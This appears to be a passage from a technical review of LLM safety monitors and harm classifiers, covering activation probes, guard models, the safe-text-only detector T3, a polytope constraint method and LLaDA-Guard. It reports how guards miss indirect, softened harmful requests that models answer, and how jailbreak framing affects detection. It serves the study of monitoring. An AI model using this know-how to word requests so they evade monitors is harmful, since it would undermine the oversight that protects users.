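Activations at the end of the prompt can also support a separate judgment of harm. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained one probe on them to predict whether a request was harmful and another to predict whether the model's reply would be unsafe. When a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the first probe gave 0.998 and the second 0.069, and the model refused. Among harmful requests alone, the second probe predicted unsafe replies with an AUROC of 0.973. What a probe measures therefore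 depends on its training labels as well as its position.

### Evidence that probes can judge harm

One result in the study favours a learned judgment more clearly. Persuasive framing lowered Latent Guard's AUROC in all 15 models, by between 0.10 and 0.37. The linear probe at the end of the request, trained on 2,000 examples per class, did not have this problem. Its AUROC on persuasively framed requests was 0.11 higher than the linear sentence-embedding classifier's, also in all 15 models. Since both classifiers were trained on the same examples, the activations probably contained useful information about these requests that the embeddings lacked.

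Probes also did well on harmless prompts with alarming wording. When Mishra and colleagues set the false-alarm rate using only these prompts, the same linear probe's detection rate for harmful prompts was a median of 47 percentage points higher than that of the refusals. Llama Guard 3 and the neural-network embedding classifier each gained only about three points. The probe and the embedding classifier were both trained on the same harmless requests that sounded alarming, but the embedding classifier learned much less from them.

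This gain came with more false alarms on jailbreak-style prompts. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless ones, while the models refused 4%. One of these prompts asked about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science but presented the question as part of a fictional system upgrade. When the threshold was adjusted to account for the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, the probe caught fewer harmful prompts than the models refused. The probe had learned not to always treat alarming words as harmful, but it still often treated jailbreak style as harmful.

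Li, Yang and colleagues also report a result that favours probes. On data from a new source, their harmful-request probes had AUROCs of 0.873–0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-count classifier. Word counts are a weak baseline, though, since sentence embeddings did better in Mishra and colleagues' tests.

Even a probe that judges the request may not apply a particular definition of harm. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors meant to check whether text broke a stated rule. One activation direction was built specifically to depend on the rule, but deleting the rule did not reduce its performance. The paper concludes that such detectors respond to a general sign of a violation.

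### Monitors mostly catch requests that models refuse

The models and their monitors may miss the same requests because both respond to blunt wording. Karne (2026) tested this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* by writing 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness. An indirect version might ask how a character in a story could take advantage of an elderly neighbour, while a blunt version might ask for a plan to rob an old woman.

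Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of eight replies complied. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

Karne then set seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows what they caught among the indirect requests:

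| Monitor | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

All seven monitors did better on the requests that Gemma refused, where catching harm mattered least. The refused and answered requests were not the same, so differences in severity could explain some of the gap. But the four text guards combined did better on refused requests in every category of harm. Combining all seven monitors did not help. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer form, the combination missed 184, while the best single monitor missed 153 at the same overall false positive rate.

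The text guards cannot have copied Gemma's plan to refuse, because they never saw its activations. Karne attributes the gap to how explicit the requests are. Inside Gemma, the harm signal that Latent Guard uses was weaker for softer versions of the same request. Mishra and colleagues think this explanation fits monitors that read activations at the end of the request. They think monitors that read at the end of the prompt miss the same harmful requests as the model because they follow its decision.

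Karne also tested the explanation by changing Qwen3Guard's activations. Adding half of the average activation difference between blunt and indirect requests raised the share of answered requests it flagged from 26% to 91%, with no change to the text. Adding a direction computed only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised the share to 70%, while random directions had almost no effect. Bluntness itself therefore seems to act as evidence of harm in this guard.

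Much of the effort of monitoring AI agents can also go to harm that the agents would refuse anyway. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that flagging such a run prevents no harm and takes up time that human reviewers could have spent on real attacks.

### Training a guard to ignore bluntness

Karne tried to correct the problem by training Qwen3Guard on requests at all three levels of explicitness. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The answered requests in this table are indirect and were not used in training.

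| Added training data | Answered requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

Training on only the harmful requests at all three levels nearly eliminated the misses, but it also taught the guard to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Including harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of the resulting false alarms. HaloGuard similarly learned to flag non-Latin scripts when its developers translated only the harmful prompts.

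Words like "kill" still caused false alarms on XSTest. Karne reduced the false alarms to 4.8% by adding harmless requests with such words at all three levels and penalising changes to the guard's original scores on harmless text. The guard still caught 87.6% of the answered requests.

Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones was less successful. Karne used 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models often refuse. Many are indirect and concern sensitive subjects, like persuasive attacks. When Karne added them to the harmful requests in their original wording, the guard caught only 3.5% of the answered requests, apparently because it had learned to treat that style as safe.

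## Classifiers trained only on safe text

A classifier trained only on safe text makes harm the residual class by design. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, T3, and argues that lists of known harms will always lag behind attackers who invent new ones. SimLBR, the image detector that draws a tight boundary around photographs, is based on similar reasoning but is also trained on fakes.

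### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 represents each prompt with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. It uses three embedding models and scales each embedding to length 1. Its main reference data are about 40,000 examples from general collections such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

T3 then measures how a new prompt sits among the safe ones. It draws a ball around each reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The balls are small where safe prompts are crowded together and large where they are sparse. T3 also draws a ball around each test prompt, using the other test prompts as its neighbours. This gives four measurements, where m is the number of reference prompts:

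| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Whether the test prompt lies inside any reference ball | 0 or 1 |
| The number of reference balls that contain it | Divided by km |
| The share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's own ball | 0 to 1 |
| Whether that ball contains any reference prompt | 0 or 1 |

Ganguly and colleagues prove that the second measurement averages 1/m when the test prompts come from the same distribution as the safe ones. With k = 5 and m = 1,000, an ordinary prompt would lie inside five reference balls on average, so the second measurement would average 5/(5 × 1,000) = 0.001. A prompt far from all the safe ones would lie inside none, so its first two measurements would be zero.

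The three embedding models give 12 measurements per prompt. T3 learns which combinations of measurements are common among safe prompts, either by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions or by using a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe data. It gives less typical combinations higher scores and flags a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold.

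A developer can set this threshold from safe data alone, for instance so that 5% of held-out safe prompts exceed it. The paper's main error measure, FPR@95, appears to be the share of harmful prompts missed at a false positive rate of 5%, and the figures below use this reading. FPR@95 is supposed to be the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the published values don't fit that definition. For example, one version of T3 has an FPR@95 of 22.17% on the OR-Bench test, which has 600 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. That matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives 22.17%.

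### Tweets and plain requests

T3's results varied widely across its 18 benchmarks. These are for the version with the one-class support vector machine:

| Benchmark | Harmful text | AUROC | Missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poly-Guard, human resources | Policy violations | 0.998 | 0.4% |
| Poly-Guard, code | Policy violations | 0.995 | 1.0% |
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 0.994 | 2.0% |
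| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful prompts | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | Harmful prompts | 0.580 | 87.6% |

Ganguly and colleagues call the guard model DuoGuard the best baseline on OffensEval, but it missed 75.2% of the harmful tweets, while Perspective API, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity, missed 51.7%. On CivilComments, Perspective did slightly better than T3, missing 14.1%. On HarmBench, a small version of Llama Guard 3 missed 36.0% when the researchers used its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts.

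T3 did best on text that looks least like the instructions in its reference data. It did much worse on harmful requests worded similarly to ordinary ones, as we would expect if it mainly detects unfamiliar text.

### Harm or a difference in source?

For most benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues compared the harmful text with held-out safe prompts from the general collections. They compared offensive tweets, for example, with these prompts rather than with harmless tweets. A detector that recognised only hashtags and slang could separate the two sets without recognising hate speech. The Poly-Guard tests also compare harmful requests about code or personnel matters with general safe prompts, so they do not measure how often T3 flags legitimate requests in those fields.

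In the WildGuardMix test, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled harmful or was adversarial. A harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak therefore counted as harmful, and flagging it improved T3's results.

T3 may also benefit from being tested on many harmful prompts at once. If a test includes thousands of offensive tweets, each tweet's nearest neighbours are probably other offensive tweets, so the ball around it is small and likely to contain no safe reference prompts. Removing the two measurements that use the test prompt's own ball raised the share of harmful text missed from 0.1% to 22.5% on OffensEval and from 1.1% to 34.9% on XSafety, a multilingual set. The OffensEval figure differs slightly from the table's because it comes from a separate comparison. In real use, a rare harmful request would mostly have harmless neighbours, so these two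 measurements might help less.

The paper has no matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The closest test uses pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two replies. T3 treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and its AUROC was about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to profanity among the chosen replies and to the similarity of the two replies in each pair. A reply may also have been rejected only because it was less helpful, so the result is weak evidence about harm. But it shows that T3 cannot separate texts whose embeddings are nearly the same.

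T3 missed only two of 46 harmful requests that the HILL jailbreak had rewritten as innocent-sounding questions from a student. However, the harmless prompts in the test came from Dolly, not from real students asking about the same subjects, so T3 could have detected the unusual framing rather than the harm.

OR-Bench gives better evidence that T3 can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Both kinds of prompt came from the same benchmark, and T3 had an AUROC of 0.934. At a false positive rate of 5%, its two versions missed 22.2% and 25.2% of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 missed 14.8%. But the researchers had refitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, so the paper's claim of 75% fewer over-refusals does not apply to a detector fitted only on general instructions. Such a detector might flag many more of the harmless prompts.

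Training can also prepare a detector for some variation in harmless text. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on harmless pairs of images and text, along with altered copies that served as artificial harmful examples. Some copies had mismatched images, some had harmful concepts inserted, and others had jailbreak-style formatting. This resembles outlier exposure with made-up outliers. The training also encouraged the detector to ignore harmless paraphrases, which could reduce false alarms on new wording, though not necessarily on new subjects. The harmful concepts came from a written policy, so the detector learned something about harm as well as about safe text.

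### From English to other languages

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, trained on English alone, works in more than 14 languages. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, T3's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. On XSafety, the Gaussian version scored between 0.947 and 0.960 in nine languages, including Arabic and Hindi.

T3's results do not rule out the problem found in MOOD, where an activation-distance detector flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations. The T3 experiment used only harmful prompts in the other languages and took its safe prompts from OpenAssistant, so a detector that flagged everything in Hindi would have an excellent AUROC on this test.

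The choice of embedding could still matter. MOOD's detector used activations from a guard model trained to classify mostly English conversations, and such activations can change a great deal with the language. Developers train multilingual embedding models to place translations close together, so a harmless greeting in Hindi might lie near its English equivalent. T3's scores on English and other languages were almost the same, which is some evidence that language had little effect. If non-English text looked more unusual, we would expect a higher AUROC on it, although AUROC on RTP-LX was already so high that there was little room for a difference.

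OpenAssistant's collection also contains conversations in many languages. Unless T3 was trained only on the English ones, its training data included safe text in some of the test languages. Translating held-out safe prompts and measuring how many T3 flags would show whether a change of language alone causes it to flag safe text.

T3's results also depend on which embedding model it uses. With a larger, four-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful text missed rose from 2.0% to 41.1% on OffensEval and from 17.2% to 39.6% on CivilComments. With an eight-billion-parameter model, T3 missed 39.8% on OffensEval and 35.1% on CivilComments. A larger embedding model may represent more of a text's meaning without making harmful text look less typical.

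### A safe region with several boundaries

Developers can also use harmful examples to shape a safe region. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, define this region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides called facets. Their method, SaP, takes a language model's activations at the last token and converts them into a list of features, f, using a small layer that sets negative values to zero. A text is safe only if it satisfies every constraint

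φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k,

where φ_k gives the direction of facet k and ξ_k is its threshold. Violating one constraint is enough to make the text unsafe.

Training adjusts the features, directions and thresholds together. A safe example adds to the loss for every facet that it violates or comes too close to:

Σ_k max(0, κ + φ_k · f − ξ_k),

where κ is the required margin. For an unsafe example, the method picks one facet, z, and adds

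max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z),

which is zero once the example lies far enough outside that facet. Fraud and threats can therefore violate different facets and need not share a feature.

Training can make either safe or harmful the default, although the name "safe region" implies that the default is harmful. If an input triggers none of the features, every φ_k · f is zero. The input is then classified as safe if all the thresholds are zero or higher, and as unsafe if any threshold is negative.

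The results suggest that the default varied between models. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used the polytope only to reject requests and tested the models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Accuracy held up for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 1.5B but fell from 63.4% to 28.5% for Ministral 8B. The polytope apparently rejected many harmless exam questions in Ministral and few in the other two models.

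Chen and colleagues' main use of the polytope is to change a model's activations until they satisfy the constraints, which steers the reply towards safety. They trained it on the three most effective attacks against each model and tested it on nine:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, original | Attacks that succeeded, with SaP | Polytope's accuracy as a classifier | Ordinary network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
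| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

Steering barely changed MMLU accuracy. But the polytope classified text less accurately than an ordinary network of the same size, so its advantage was in steering. Steering also made some of Ministral's replies to attacks incoherent, and an incoherent reply can count as a successful defence.

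Ministral's average accuracy across 14 categories of harm rose from 76.8% to 82.5% as the number of facets, or boundaries around the safe region, increased from one to 40. Without category labels, one facet came to respond most strongly to words about bullying, another to sexual content and a third to kidnapping. At least some facets therefore detect particular harms, so a new kind of harm could still pass if it triggered none of the facets.

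### Which label explains the text better?

A classifier can also model what both safe and harmful text look like. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard from a masked-diffusion language model, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. The guard tries to reconstruct a text twice, once with the label "unsafe" and once with the label "safe", and compares the results:

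s = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe).

If the two labels are equally common, sigmoid(s) is the estimated probability that the text is unsafe. The guard estimates each term by hiding 15% of the tokens, measuring how well it predicts them, and averaging over three random selections.

In the question "How do I kill a mosquito?", suppose "kill" adds 1.0 to s because it is more common in unsafe text, while "mosquito" subtracts 2.5. If the other words make no difference, s is −1.5 and the probability of "unsafe" is 0.18. An ordinary guard could learn the same thing, but its training loss depends only on the label. LLaDA-Guard's loss also includes a term for predicting the text itself under the correct label, so it has to learn about words that are not needed to separate the classes. The generative classifiers of Li, Kumar and Pathak resist shortcuts for the same reason.

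Lek and colleagues trained the guard on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and AEGIS 2.0. The table compares it with three other guards on average F1 over six benchmarks and on false alarms in PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Guard | Average F1 | False alarms on PHTest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 12.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 19.8% |
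| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 5.2% |

LLaDA-Guard matched WildGuard's F1 with about half the false alarms. It also flagged none of the 339 harmless prompts in NotInject, which contain words typical of prompt-injection attacks. On XSTest, however, its F1 was 88.8, below WildGuard's 94.6.

LLaDA-Guard also relied less on the user's prompt when judging a reply. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe replies with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. The share of replies flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard.

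To test whether the scoring method mattered, the researchers had the same trained model predict only the label. Its average F1 over five benchmarks was 4.1 points lower than with the reconstruction method. This comparison somewhat favours reconstruction, because training had optimised the model for it.

LLaDA-Guard has no built-in default for unfamiliar text. If a text fits both labels equally badly, the two terms cancel, so s is zero and the probability is 0.5. An ordinary text that fits both labels equally well gets the same score. The size of the two terms could be used to distinguish these cases, as T3's approach would, but the subtraction discards that information. The tests show that the guard relies less on shortcuts, but they don't show that it recognises new harms, because none of them left a whole category of harm out of training.

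### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a small false positive rate produces a lot of false alarms if nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (about 0.9%) are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

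A false positive rate of 1% is realistic, or even optimistic, for some guards. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were harmful and Llama Guard caught 90% of them, about 0.5% of its flags would be correct. T3 has a 5% false positive rate and 41.5% recall on HarmBench, so under 0.1% of its flags would be correct.

Unfamiliar harmless use makes the problem worse. A threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe requests does not guarantee the same rate for a new language or profession. Suppose 5% of harmless requests come from new users whose language is absent from the reference data, and the detector flags 98% of them. The overall false positive rate becomes

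0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 98% = 5.85%.

The detector then raises about 58,500 false alarms per million requests, and only 0.15% of its flags are correct.

A novelty detector measures how unusual a text is, so it can miss harmful text in a familiar form. When Ganguly and colleagues tried plain Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings, its AUROC on AdvBench was 0.27, meaning that it usually ranked the harmful instructions as more typical than held-out safe prompts. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would let even more harmful instructions through.

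Novelty may be more useful for deciding what people should review than for blocking requests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail at the security company Sangfor that looks for conversations whose meaning is far from that of its training data, even if their phrasing is ordinary. It groups the most unusual ones and sends only groups of at least 30 conversations for review. In one case, this exposed requests for help with gambling that the guardrail had let through.

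Grouping similar flagged requests saves reviewers from reading thousands of isolated oddities, but rare harms take a long time to form a group. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a tenth of those involve the same new kind of harm, even a detector that caught every case would need about three million requests to find 30 examples.
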